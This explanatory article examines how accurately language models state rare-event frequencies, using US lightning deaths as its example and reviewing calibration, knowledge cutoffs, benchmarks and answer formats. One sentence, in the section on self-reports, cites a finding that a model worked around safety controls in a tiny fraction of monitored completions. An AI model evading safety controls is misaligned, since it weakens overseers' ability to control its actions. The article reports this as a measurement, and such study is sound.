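# How reliably language models report rare events and what they know about them

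## What a model is asked to report and where its answer comes from

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them questions they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia or put to a well-read friend. Some of these questions are about rare events, such as how many people die of a certain infection or whether a strange news story is true. A rare event is one with a low frequency in a stated population and period, usually below 1 in 100 and often far below. Answers about rare events are hard to judge by intuition, because few readers have any sense of the difference between one in a million and one in seventeen million, and a badly wrong number seems as plausible as the right one.

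People often confuse four questions: how often a kind of event happens, whether a particular event happened, whether the model knows the answer, and how often the model itself behaves in some way. Each needs a different kind of evidence, so checking an answer starts with establishing which question was asked. Deaths by lightning in the United States are a convenient example for all four, because a government agency counts the deaths every year and lists each one.

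### Four questions about lightning

A frequency report is a model's statement of how often something happens in the world. For lightning deaths in the United States, anyone can calculate the correct rate from public data. The National Weather Service's *Summary of Natural Hazard Statistics for 2025 in the United States* (2026) lists 20 lightning deaths. The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) puts the population at 341.8 million on July 1, 2025. The rate for 2025 was therefore about 0.06 deaths per million people, or 1 in 17 million.

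Even this simple calculation is inexact. The weather service counts deaths in Puerto Rico, Guam and the Virgin Islands, while the census figure leaves out Puerto Rico's 3.2 million people. One victim on the 2025 list from the National Weather Service (2025) was a man fishing from a boat at Villalba, Puerto Rico, and without him the rate falls to 1 in 18 million. A newer list from the National Weather Service (2026), which the agency labels preliminary, has 21 deaths for 2025, which raises the rate to about 1 in 16 million. A fair marker would accept any answer in that range, but not 1 in a million.

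The rate is also per person per year, and an event that is rare at that scale can be nearly certain across a large population or over many years. If deaths occur independently at an average of 20 a year, the probability of a year with no deaths is e<sup>−20</sup>, about 2 in a billion.

Whether a particular event happened is a separate question from how often such events happen. On August 20, 2026, lightning killed a man at Cape Charles, Virginia. FOX Weather's *Lightning strike kills man in Virginia* (2026) put the strike at around 3:40 in the afternoon, and the weather service's list describes the victim as a 41-year-old sitting on a beach. Someone who thinks "one in seventeen million, so probably not" has answered the question about frequency. That figure is the chance that a person picked in advance will die this way, but some twenty people a year do, and the news reports their deaths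 afterwards. The story's credibility depends on how often a town manager and a national list would both report such a death if none had occurred.

Two models asked whether they know how many people lightning killed in 2025 can give opposite answers and both be right, because one may know the number and the other may not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. The Cape Charles death came two months later, so without a web search, the model's correct answer to a question about it is "I don't know." The weather service had published a preliminary list of 2025 deaths well before June 2026, so the model may have learned that year's total, but only testing it would show whether it did.

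The remaining question is how often a model gives people the odds of being struck by lightning when they ask for the odds of dying from it. No agency publishes that figure. The evidence is in transcripts, and a model answering in one conversation normally has no record of the others. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a figure the company got by monitoring the model's use rather than by asking the model. Statements about what a model knows and how it behaves are both self-reports, but the first kind can be checked by asking the model factual questions and marking its answers, while the second requires someone to count how often the behavior occurs.

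### How a model comes by an answer

Language models are first trained to predict text. Aalto University's course material *Pre-training and Fine-tuning* describes models trained on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, websites and scientific papers. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts about lightning to the extent that they help it continue sentences about lightning, and nobody gives it a table of lightning deaths.

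The sentences a model has read about lightning deaths disagree. The newspaper Times News reported an average of 51 deaths a year, which is correct for 1984 to 2013. An older National Weather Service page gives 43 a year for 1989 to 2018 and 27 a year for 2009 to 2018. The current ten-year average is 20. All four numbers are correct for their own periods, but a model that has read them all has to choose one to complete "lightning kills about". The problem is worse for the odds. The same older page gives 1 in 1,222,000 as the odds of being struck in a given year, whether or not the strike is fatal. An archived page of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *Lightning*, puts the odds of a strike at 1 in 500,000, while the CDC's *Lightning Strike Victim Data* now puts them at less than one in a million. A model that gives 1 in 1,222,000 as the risk of death is wrong by a factor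 of 14, even though it may have copied the number correctly from a government website.

After this stage, a model only continues text. A University of New Mexico teaching page shows this with two versions of one small model, from before and after further training. The earlier version continues a user's worried message as if it were a passage of text, because nothing marks it as one side of a conversation. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they show the model good answers and then reward the kind people prefer. Anthropic, for example, engages workers through outside platforms for what it calls preference selection.

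Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that models seem reluctant to express uncertainty. They suggest one possible reason is that the people whose preferences shape the training mark down answers that express it. If so, a model's firm tone in an answer about lightning is weaker evidence that the answer is right than the same tone from a careful person.

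Some products also let the model search the web before it answers. A model whose training ended in June can then find the Cape Charles death, but it can also find the page with 27 deaths a year. Whether the model searches at all is uncertain enough that *BlindToChange* (2026) introduced a benchmark to test if AI agents look for changes when nobody asks them to.

### Two chains from event to report

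Courts and psychologists have long thought of human testimony as a chain in which something happens and a person perceives it, remembers it, and later tells it. A model's report also comes from a chain of four steps.

| Human chain | Where it can fail | Model chain | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Its nature is ambiguous: a tree killed the man, but lightning felled the tree | Event | The same ambiguity |
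| Perception | Distance, noise, too short a glance | Text | Nobody wrote the event down, the writer got it wrong, or old accounts outnumber new ones |
| Memory | Details fade, and later talk mixes in | Model | Training ended too early, the fact came up too seldom, or similar figures blend |
| Testimony | A leading question, a wish to please | Answer | The wording of the question, a trained habit of sounding sure, a poor search or none |

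The rows match less neatly than the table suggests. A witness perceives the event itself, whereas a model learns from text that is already somebody's testimony. The model's chain therefore contains at least one complete human chain and usually several, as when a report passes from a bystander at Cape Charles to the town manager, then to a reporter, a web page and finally the model. *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of fact-checking by models, traced some of their failures to false or outdated statements in the training data. Writers also mention unusual things more often, and ordinary things less often, than their real frequency would justify, which researchers call reporting bias.

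Official records have the same weakness in milder form. *Assessment of lightning mortality in the United States from 1979 to 2023* (Marion, Lanning and Brown, 2026) compares the weather service's counts with death certificates. For 2023, the certificates show 18 deaths and the weather service lists 14. The service draws on media reports, public safety agencies and private individuals. The certificates exclude people killed by fires that lightning started or trees it brought down. They also record deaths by place of residence, so the Cape Charles victim, who came from Colorado, would count as a Colorado death. Over 2006 to 2023 the two series moved closely together and did not differ significantly on average, which supports the general level but doesn't settle the 2023 figure. The records also contain small errors, such as a death in the weather service's 2026 list dated "Saturday" August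 26, which was a Wednesday.

Outdated text is a bigger problem than any of these. Marion and colleagues' data show 100 deaths in 1982, a rate of 4.32 per ten million people, more than seven times the rate for 2025. Old text stays in circulation, and a model can keep repeating it even after learning newer information. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units into others. On one set of absorbed units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date. Most models that knew of the change would therefore seem outdated if asked without a date, and a tester could mistake their failure to report the change for missing knowledge.

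The knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model should have no training data, is also uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found three different dates for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B: the developer's stated cutoff was July 2024, the model's own answer was September 2021, and a test of where its reliable answers stop gave September 2023. On questions about later events, the model declined 32.2%, up from 5.9%, so it still answered most of them. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.3-70B instead overstated how recent its knowledge was. Its factual accuracy dropped to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023.

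When asked for its training cutoff, a model sometimes repeats a date from its system prompt, the standing instructions that a platform places ahead of the user's words, rather than drawing on what it learned in training. That date can be wrong. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, dmarkin reported that the prompt gave June 2024, while the model's documentation gives August 31, 2025. A model's knowledge can also extend a few months past the official cutoff, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns, so a tester who needs an event that the model cannot have learned in training should choose one from after the model's release.

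### Right on average, and no use for any one answer

Suppose a model answers ten factual questions, says each time that it is 80% confident, and gets eight right. Its confidence matches its record. That match is calibration: agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true. (Ten answers are far too few to establish it. A model that is right only 60% of the time will still get eight or more out of ten about once in six tries.)

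The model gave all ten answers the same 80% confidence, so its confidence can't be used to identify the two wrong ones. It lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average level. Steyvers and Peters call this sensitivity and describe a common measure of it, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, this model scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

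A second model might put 95% on the eight right answers and 20% on the two wrong ones. Its average confidence is also 80%, and its discrimination is perfect. A third might put 60% on the right answers and 50% on the wrong ones. That model is badly underconfident, averaging 58% when it is right 80% of the time, but it still ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so a user who knew it was underconfident could rely on it. Real models tend to fall somewhere in between. Steyvers and Peters show that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.778 on a multiple-choice test but reported more confidence than its accuracy justified. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites studies on both sides of the dispute over how well current models do.

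A model can be calibrated without discriminating between cases if it knows only the base rate, which is how common something is before any evidence about the particular case. The first model could have arrived at its 80% confidence just by knowing that it usually gets eight in ten right. Similarly, a forecaster who gives every American a 1 in 17 million chance of dying by lightning this year will be about right overall but won't identify who is at higher risk. Evidence about each person improves the estimate. Marion and colleagues' rates for 2018 to 2023 work out at roughly 1 in 9 million a year for men and 1 in 50 million for women, so based on sex alone, a man's estimated risk is about five times a woman's.

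The difference matters when a model may decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Suppose each model drops its two least confident answers. The model with 95s and 20s drops both errors and gets all eight remaining answers right. The model with ten identical 80s has to drop two at random. It has a 1 in 45 chance of dropping both errors, and its accuracy on the remaining eight is still 80% on average.

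How many more wrong answers a model gives when it abstains less therefore depends on its discrimination. Anthropic (2026) measures this by asking its models factual questions on 41 subjects, with no way to look anything up, and marking each answer right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, and slightly more wrong ones, and its net score, which weighs right answers against wrong ones, was higher. In Anthropic's closed-book tests, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than the older Mythos 5 and also gave more right and more wrong answers, but its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

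## Building test questions from known frequencies

The lightning rate would make a poor test question because the counts are on public web pages that a model may have read. A model could answer "1 in 17 million" by reasoning about storms and populations or by remembering a sentence. Users need to know which it did because most questions about rare events have no published answer. A model that can only recall published rates will fail on those questions, and a test made of published rates won't reveal this weakness.

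Testers can avoid this problem by computing answers that nobody has written down. A survey file with one row per respondent can yield an enormous number of percentages, such as the share of women over 60 in Ohio who have asthma and no high-school diploma, but its publishers print only a few. The tester calculates one of the others and asks the model to estimate it. Two benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) from late 2025 work this way.

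### Percentages from national surveys

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) draws on ten public datasets about the United States, including the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the CDC's telephone survey of health behavior, a national survey of drug use and the FBI's arrest statistics. Its benchmark, hosted on a site called the LLM Observatory, has 169 tasks. In 75 of them, the model has to say how an outcome varies with one trait, as in diabetes by age group. The other 94 have yes-or-no outcomes and combine two to five traits, as in diabetes by age, sex, race and income.

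Plečko and colleagues ask the questions in two ways, called here the letter method and the menu method. In the letter method, the prompt asks about one person, for example whether someone aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and labels the answers A and B. With open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), a tester can read the probability of each possible next token. If the letter for "yes" has probability 0.01 and the letter for "no" has 0.03, the recorded answer is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Models sometimes give a letter more probability because of its position, so the testers average over different orderings of the answers.

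In the menu method, the model gives the probability directly by choosing from a list of 5-point bands, running from 0%–5% to 95%–100%, with separate options for exactly 0% and exactly 100%. The midpoint of the chosen band is used as its answer.

Scoring starts from a distance between the true distribution P and the model's distribution Q. For each group x and each possible answer y, the scorer takes the absolute difference between the two probabilities, then adds these up with each group weighted by its share of the population:

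D(Q, P) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x) Σ<sub>y</sub> |P(y | x) − Q(y | x)|

The score compares this with D<sub>0</sub>, the distance that an ignorant answer would have:

S = 100 × max(1 − D(Q, P) / D<sub>0</sub>, 0)

The ignorant answer gives every option the same probability. Yes-or-no outcomes have a second ignorant answer, which is 0% for everyone, or 100% if the true average is above half. Whichever of the two is closer to the truth sets D<sub>0</sub>. The benchmark also allows for sampling error in the surveys, so a model can score 100 without matching the data exactly.

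With the letter method, the best open-weight models averaged 22 out of 100 on the one-trait tasks and 17 on the tasks with several traits. With the menu method, they averaged 41 and 33. The scores date from November 2025 and are for models that were already old, such as Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

The models' scores look worse when compared with a simple baseline that gives the national average for every group. For diabetes, the baseline's answer is always the share of all Americans who have it, whether the group is young or old, rich or poor. This baseline averages 46 on 63 of the several-trait tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini beat the open-weight models there, but Plečko and colleagues conclude that if the baseline's result counted as zero, every model they tested would score close to zero. The baseline has an unfair advantage because it takes the average from the answer key. Still,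 a user can often look up a national average, and using it for every group would have worked about as well as asking one of these models.

The models may have memorized even the little they got right. They did best on arrests, census questions, college degrees and occupations, and agencies publish the exact tables online for three of those four sources. Plečko and colleagues looked for memorization by measuring entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. A model reproducing a memorized answer should have both low entropy and a high score, but they found no such pattern in Llama 3 8B or Phi-4. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because both models are small and a partly memorized table could improve an estimate without concentrating the model's probability on one option.

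They also gave GPT-4.1 web access on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, eight of them about marijuana use. It scored zero on all 11 again. The percentages may be hard to find online, which would be good for the benchmark, or the model may have searched badly.

Another of their experiments bears on how a model could learn a rate. They sampled respondents from the drug-use survey in their true proportions, had a model write 2,500 short biographies of them, and trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the biographies. With the menu method, Llama improved on six of the ten one-trait tasks and Mistral on three. On the 33 tasks with several traits, both models scored zero before and after training. This counts against the idea that models easily learn frequencies from text as long as it has the right proportions, but it doesn't prove that they can't learn them from text, because 2,500 biographies is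 a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining.

### Averages from random filters

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) went further to avoid memorized answers by randomizing the questions. They used job listings from Glassdoor, company finances from PitchBook, and NHANES, a federal survey that combines interviews with physical examinations. Their program picks up to three attributes at random, keeps the rows that match, and calculates an average over them, discarding the result if too few rows remain. One resulting question is the mean weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a given level. Presumably nobody has published that number, but a person who knows how weight relates to diabetes could make a decent guess.

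The program also discards any statistic that the filters moved less than 5% from the average for the whole dataset. Without that rule, a model could be right by reciting the overall average, like the guesser who earned 46. The 5% threshold is low, so a model that does this can still land within about 5% of some answers. The finished benchmark has 178 statistics, of which 159 involve at least one filter.

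Instead of a score out of 100, Renda and colleagues measured each estimate in observations. They drew five random rows from the group in question (five patients, say, or five job listings), estimated the average from those five alone, and checked whether the model or the small sample came closer. In October 2025 they put the models' estimates at about five observations' worth. The win rates for o4-mini, at four sample sizes, differ a great deal between datasets:

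| How often o4-mini's estimate beat the sample (2025) | 5 rows | 10 rows | 20 rows | 30 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor (jobs) | 37.0% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| PitchBook (companies) | 50.8% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| NHANES (health) | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |

On health, the model's estimates were usually more accurate than estimates from a sample of five patients, but usually less accurate than those from a sample of thirty. On jobs, they were usually less accurate than estimates from five listings. The PitchBook row is odd because the result was the same for samples of five and thirty. This is probably because a few enormous companies dominate averages such as total funding, and samples of either size usually miss them.

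The win rates also somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. A model can come closer than the sample on most questions and still have a larger average error if its misses are big. Most of the models had average errors no better than the five-row sample's. The estimates were more useful as a starting point. When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's estimate with thirty PitchBook rows, the combination beat the thirty rows alone 81.6% of the time. With thirty NHANES rows, it did so 50.4% of the time, so the estimate didn't help.

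### What happens at 1 in 10,000

Neither benchmark can show whether a model knows the rate of a rare event. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and a model working from the menu picks 0%–5%. The benchmark records 2.5%, which is 250 times too high. The distance D is 0.0498, on a scale that runs up to 2. The same arithmetic for other rates gives this:

| True rate | Recorded 2.5% is too high by | Distance D | Score if D<sub>0</sub> comes from an even split | Score if D<sub>0</sub> comes from a flat 0% |
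|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1.25 times | 0.010 | 99 | 75 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.5 times | 0.030 | 97 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 times | 0.048 | 95 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250 times | 0.050 | 95 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 25,000 times | 0.050 | 95 | 0 |

The last column applies to yes-or-no outcomes. If the true rate is below 1.25%, no available answer can score above zero, because the 0%–5% band is further from the truth than 0% is, and 0% is itself the ignorant answer. A model that knows the rate perfectly therefore gets the same zero as one that has no idea. The tasks include lifetime heroin use by age, so some of the youngest groups probably have rates below 1.25%.

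The letter method has no bands, so a model could in principle assign "yes" a probability of exactly 0.01%. But the method uses the same distance measure, which puts 0.01% and 2.5% only 0.05 apart. Plečko and colleagues chose this measure over a common alternative, Kullback–Leibler divergence, partly "to avoid sensitivity to low-probability events". That is sensible for a benchmark about income, voting and blood pressure, but a rare-event test needs that sensitivity.

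Most OpenEstimate questions are about averages, such as a salary or a cholesterol level. Answers are measured by how many observations they are worth, which doesn't work when the quantity is a small probability. For proportions, the small-sample estimate starts from the assumption that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so n observations with k cases give an estimate of (k + 1) / (n + 2). A sample of five people will almost never include anyone with a 1-in-10,000 condition, so the estimate is 1/7, or about 14%. With thirty people, it is 1/32, or about 3.1%. A model that answered 3% would be wrong by a factor of 300, but its answer would still count as worth more than thirty observations.

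Surveys also contain too few cases of very rare events. A survey that finds one case among 10,000 respondents could easily have found none or three, so nobody could confidently grade a model's answer against it. Filtering the respondents makes this worse because each added condition shrinks the group.

### What newer models have done

The models in both benchmarks are old as of December 2026. Several 2026 studies use newer models, and interpreting their results requires knowing the dates and quantities involved.

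The closest follow-up, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, April 2026), used 400 questions written from four datasets, again asking for subgroup figures that don't appear in print. The models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. The median error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16% to 21% for Gemini 3 Pro, though when Gemini's error was 16%, it gave no usable answer to more than a fifth of the questions. GPT-5.2's median error ranged from 37% to 71%, depending on how much reasoning it did. The ranges that models gave as 95% certain contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

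An error of 23% on a 1-in-10,000 event would be excellent, but these results give no reason to expect it. Hobor and colleagues call a condition rare when its true rate is below 20%. In that group, the models came closer than always guessing 50% would on 97.5% of questions. This is easy to do, because if the true rate is 10%, any answer below 50% is closer. Where the true rate was above 50%, the models beat the 50% guess only 57.8% of the time, and on the NHANES questions their median answer was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. They seem to have guessed low for health conditions when unsure. A model that does this would look well informed on a test containing only rare conditions.

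Web search didn't reliably help either. In a small trial with 25 questions per dataset, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four models in the trial, may have improved, but the difference could be due to chance.

For models current in late 2026, the closest result to OpenEstimate's concerns a very different quantity. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 what fraction of a benchmark's questions a named AI system would get right. In November 2026, they found its estimates about as informative as four of that system's graded answers on one set of cases (90% interval 0 to 10) and eight on another. Comparing these figures with the "about five" from 2025 doesn't show whether models have improved, because guessing the accuracy of an AI system may be harder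 or easier than guessing the weight of diabetics.

Their study is more useful here for how it handles memory. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each picked the stronger system in 77% to 80% of pairs released before the model's own training cutoff. Always picking the newer system was right 64% of the time. On eight benchmarks released after Opus 5.5's cutoff, its advantage over that rule shrank to 2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. The older GPT-4.1 went from 21 points better than the rule before its cutoff to 4 points worse after it. Some of the drop is not due to memory, since a simple statistical formula based on features such as name and release date also did worse on newer systems. Even so, a tester who had used only older material would have greatly overestimated these models.

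In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on base rates in November 2026. The prompt gives a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30%, and the model must combine it with the result of an imperfect test. This measures whether a model can use a given rate, which is a separate skill from knowing the rate. One of the measures treats every answer below 0.5% as 0.5%.

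Only one of these 2026 tests goes far below 1%, and it asks for diagnoses. *One Score, Two Decisions* (August 2026) groups rare diseases by their prevalence class in Orphanet, a reference database. The models' first diagnosis was most often correct for diseases that affect 1 to 9 people in 100,000, less often correct in the next rarer class, and almost never correct in the rarest. But a model can fail to recognize a disease and still know how rare it is, or recognize it without knowing its prevalence. None of these studies reports how accurately a late-2026 model states a rate of 1 in 10,000.

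### What a rare-event question set needs

A tester who wants that result has to build the questions from something larger than a survey, starting with an official count from a register that tries to record every case, such as death certificates, births, notifiable diseases or aircraft accidents. The size of the count determines how precise the answer key can be. A question about how many people lightning killed in 2025 has one right answer, 20. A question about the underlying risk has a less certain answer, because chance alone moves the count from year to year. A count of 20 is compatible with a long-run average of about 12 to 31 deaths a year, or an annual risk between 1 in 28 million and 1 in 11 million.

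With 100 cases, the uncertainty shrinks to about 20% either way, which is enough to test whether models are wrong by factors of ten. Reaching 100 cases takes about 10,000 people for a 1-in-100 event and a million people for a 1-in-10,000 event. For an event with a rate of 1 in 10 million per year, it takes a billion person-years, or about three years of data on the whole United States population. Hobor and colleagues required at least 500 responses in each group, but a group of 500 would contain, on average, only 0.05 cases of a 1-in-10,000 event.

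The population used to calculate the frequency must match the count, and the question must state the period. The question must also define the event precisely enough that a model doesn't give the correct figure for a different one, such as lightning strikes instead of deaths. Answers to "What are the odds of being hit by lightning?" can't be marked because the question specifies neither a population nor a period. A test could instead ask, "In 2025, how many people per million residents of the 50 states and the District of Columbia died from a lightning strike there?"

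The rates should then cover several powers of ten, with a similar number of questions at each level. Drug labeling offers a ready-made ladder. VUMC's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026), a news article from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, gives the European Commission's recommended terms for side effects:

| Term | People affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | More than 1 in 10 |
| Common | Up to 1 in 10 |
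| Uncommon | Up to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | Up to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Up to 1 in 10,000 |

The scale's lowest category, "very rare," is too broad for this purpose. It has no lower limit, so a side effect in 1 person out of 20,000 would fall in the same category as death by lightning. A tester should add levels at 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, and let the model answer with any number instead of choosing from a list.

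The test should keep the common events at the top of the ladder because they expose a model that answers "very few" to everything. Hobor and colleagues would have missed this habit if they had asked only about conditions below 20%. More questions at each level also make the estimated success rate more precise. If a model gets within a factor of three on 10 out of 20 questions at one level, its true success rate there could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

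Test questions grouped by frequency should exclude events with no reliable count. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, only 372 of the 780 diseases had a documented prevalence class. If the rest had been grouped with the less rare diseases, they would have made up 57% of that group and cut accuracy on it from roughly 40% to 19%, which would have hidden much of the collapse in accuracy on the rarest diseases.

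Memorization is harder to rule out for official counts than for survey data because agencies publish their totals. Random filters still work if the register has individual records. For example, a tester can use a published list of lightning deaths with age, sex, place and activity to ask how many men over 50 were killed near water in a given span of years, a count the agency is unlikely to have tabulated. Each filter removes cases, so the tester has to pool more years to keep the count near 100.

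Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, used further checks on a related task in November 2026. They asked models how strongly each feature in a dataset predicts an outcome such as a house price. In one check they replaced the feature names with labels like "feature_1". Claude Opus 4.7 then gave the same neutral default every time, so anything it had contributed came from the names. In another they attached the wrong descriptions to the features. They also used New York housing data from 2026, which is newer than the training data of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. That model's estimates still cut the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best conventional method, which is the best evidence in the study that it was using general knowledge.

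The equivalent test for rare events asks the same question about a year before the model's training cutoff and a year after it. If the model is accurate for 2024 but repeats the 2024 figure for a later year in which the count doubled, it was reproducing a memorized figure. Most rates change slowly, so an accurate answer for the later year proves little unless the tester picks events whose frequency changed substantially.

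Zou and Liu also found that errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and models from two companies, and that the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. Twenty answers about lightning therefore reveal little more about what the model knows than one does, so a tester with the budget for 2,000 calls will learn more from 2,000 different questions than from 100 questions asked 20 times each.

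## Asking the model for a probability

A model can give very different numbers depending on the form of the answer, so a tester has to choose that form as well as write good questions. The tester can read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, ask a yes-or-no question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state an estimate. The estimate can be a percentage, "1 in N", a range, or a word such as "unlikely".

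| Form of answer | Cost of one estimate | What it hides below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word probability | One call, if the provider reveals these probabilities | Whether the event is rare or the model just seldom writes that word |
| Repeated yes-or-no answers | About 30,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing one "yes" at 1 in 10,000 | Any event too rare to turn up in the calls made |
| Percentage | One call | Differences between rates that all round to 0% or 1% |
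| "1 in N" | One call | Little, but a round N may be a stock phrase |
| Range | One call, plus questions with known answers to correct the width | How rare the event could be, if the range starts at 0% |
| Word | One call, plus another to turn the word into a number | Differences of many powers of ten |

### Next words and repeated answers

Next-word probabilities can be poorly calibrated, although they seem like the most direct evidence because the model produces them anyway. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested them with sentences whose numbers determine the right probabilities. In one, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply the color he grabs. Red should get 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%, according to Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric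 Calibration* (2025), the research team's summary.

The figure is useless as a probability, even though always picking red would be the best strategy for guessing the color. It is especially misleading at the low end. Blue got at most 0.3%, which looks like the rate of a rare event, but its real chance was 49.7%.

The order of the words mattered too. When purple came before white, GPT-4o-mini gave purple nearly all the probability regardless of the numbers. When white came first, it favored the more common color in 99 of 100 examples. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the six models averaged between 0.40 and 0.50, worse than the 0.27 from assigning probabilities at random. Kensho later found similar problems with GPT-5.2, which always picked the larger number, and GPT-4.1-mini, which almost always picked the first option. Many newer models can't be tested this way because their providers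 don't reveal next-word probabilities.

Reading next-word probabilities works better when the possible next words are numbers. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked for rough quantities as powers of ten, so that 3 meant 1,000 and −1 meant 0.1. Ranges built from GPT-4o-mini's next-word probabilities contained the right answer 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 59% to 64% for ranges the model wrote out. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests reading the probabilities of candidate estimates ("−6", "−7") instead of those of "yes" and "no".

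Counting repeated answers has a weakness similar to that of the marble test. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to name one destination for a traveler leaving Indianapolis. At a low randomness setting, the model chose Chicago O'Hare every time. At the maximum setting, it chose O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago's other airport, Midway, the rest. When they instead asked for a probability for each airport, twenty calls produced 35 different destinations.

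Huang and colleagues had no true distribution to compare the two sets of results with, so their finding shows only that the two methods measure different things. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared both methods with human data and found that written-out distributions came closer for most general-purpose models. Repeated sampling is also impractical for rare events. Even if a model sampled faithfully, it would take about 51 million calls to have a 95% chance of getting at least one lightning death.

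### Percentages and "1 in N"

Asking for a percentage takes one call, but models use few of the numbers available. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models how confident they were in their own answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. GPT-5.2 gave a multiple of five 94% of the time. On a deliberately awkward scale from 3 to 38, where only 7 of the 36 values are multiples of five, they still made up 58% of its responses.

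Confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings on the usual 0 to 100 scale for every model. But the 0 to 20 scale would be a bad choice for rare events because its first step above zero is 5%, which brings back the problem of the 5-point answer bands.

Allowing decimals helps somewhat. Jhang described a keen hiker and birdwatcher to GPT-6.1 Sol and asked how likely it was that he both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model answered 2%. When a separate prompt asked for five estimates with weights, they ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.9%. The model can therefore give values below 1%, but dropping one zero after the decimal point from a much smaller probability makes it ten times too high. The risk of death by lightning, for example, is about 0.0000059% a year.

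Asking for the extra detail can also make answers worse. In questions that combined a base rate with a test result, Jhang found that asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for five unweighted estimates. That increase is larger than the entire probability of any event below 1%. Using or ignoring the weights a model had supplied changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request itself had changed the estimates.

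A model that answers in the form "1 in N" can't drop leading zeros from a decimal or answer 0%. The case for this format is based more on arithmetic than on experiments. Jhang compared percentages with counts out of 10,000, but only as formats for the numbers given to the model, which answered in percentages either way.

The result of combining several "1 in N" answers depends on which quantity you average. Suppose a model outputs 1 in 1 million once and 1 in 100 million the next time. Averaging the two values of N gives about 1 in 50 million, while averaging the two probabilities gives about 1 in 2 million. Averaging the powers of ten (6 and 8) gives 1 in 10 million, which is a factor of 10 from each answer. This is the better summary when answers are off by a factor rather than by a fixed amount.

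### Ranges and words

When models give a range to show how unsure they are, they make it too narrow. Epstein and colleagues tested small models from 2024 and 2025, and found that ranges meant to have a 99% chance of containing the truth did so about 65% of the time, and that asking for more certainty barely widened them. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), a forecasting test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result for 90% ranges, which contained the truth 79.1% of the time. In the data-analysis tasks of *CausalDS* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the truth only 46% of the time.

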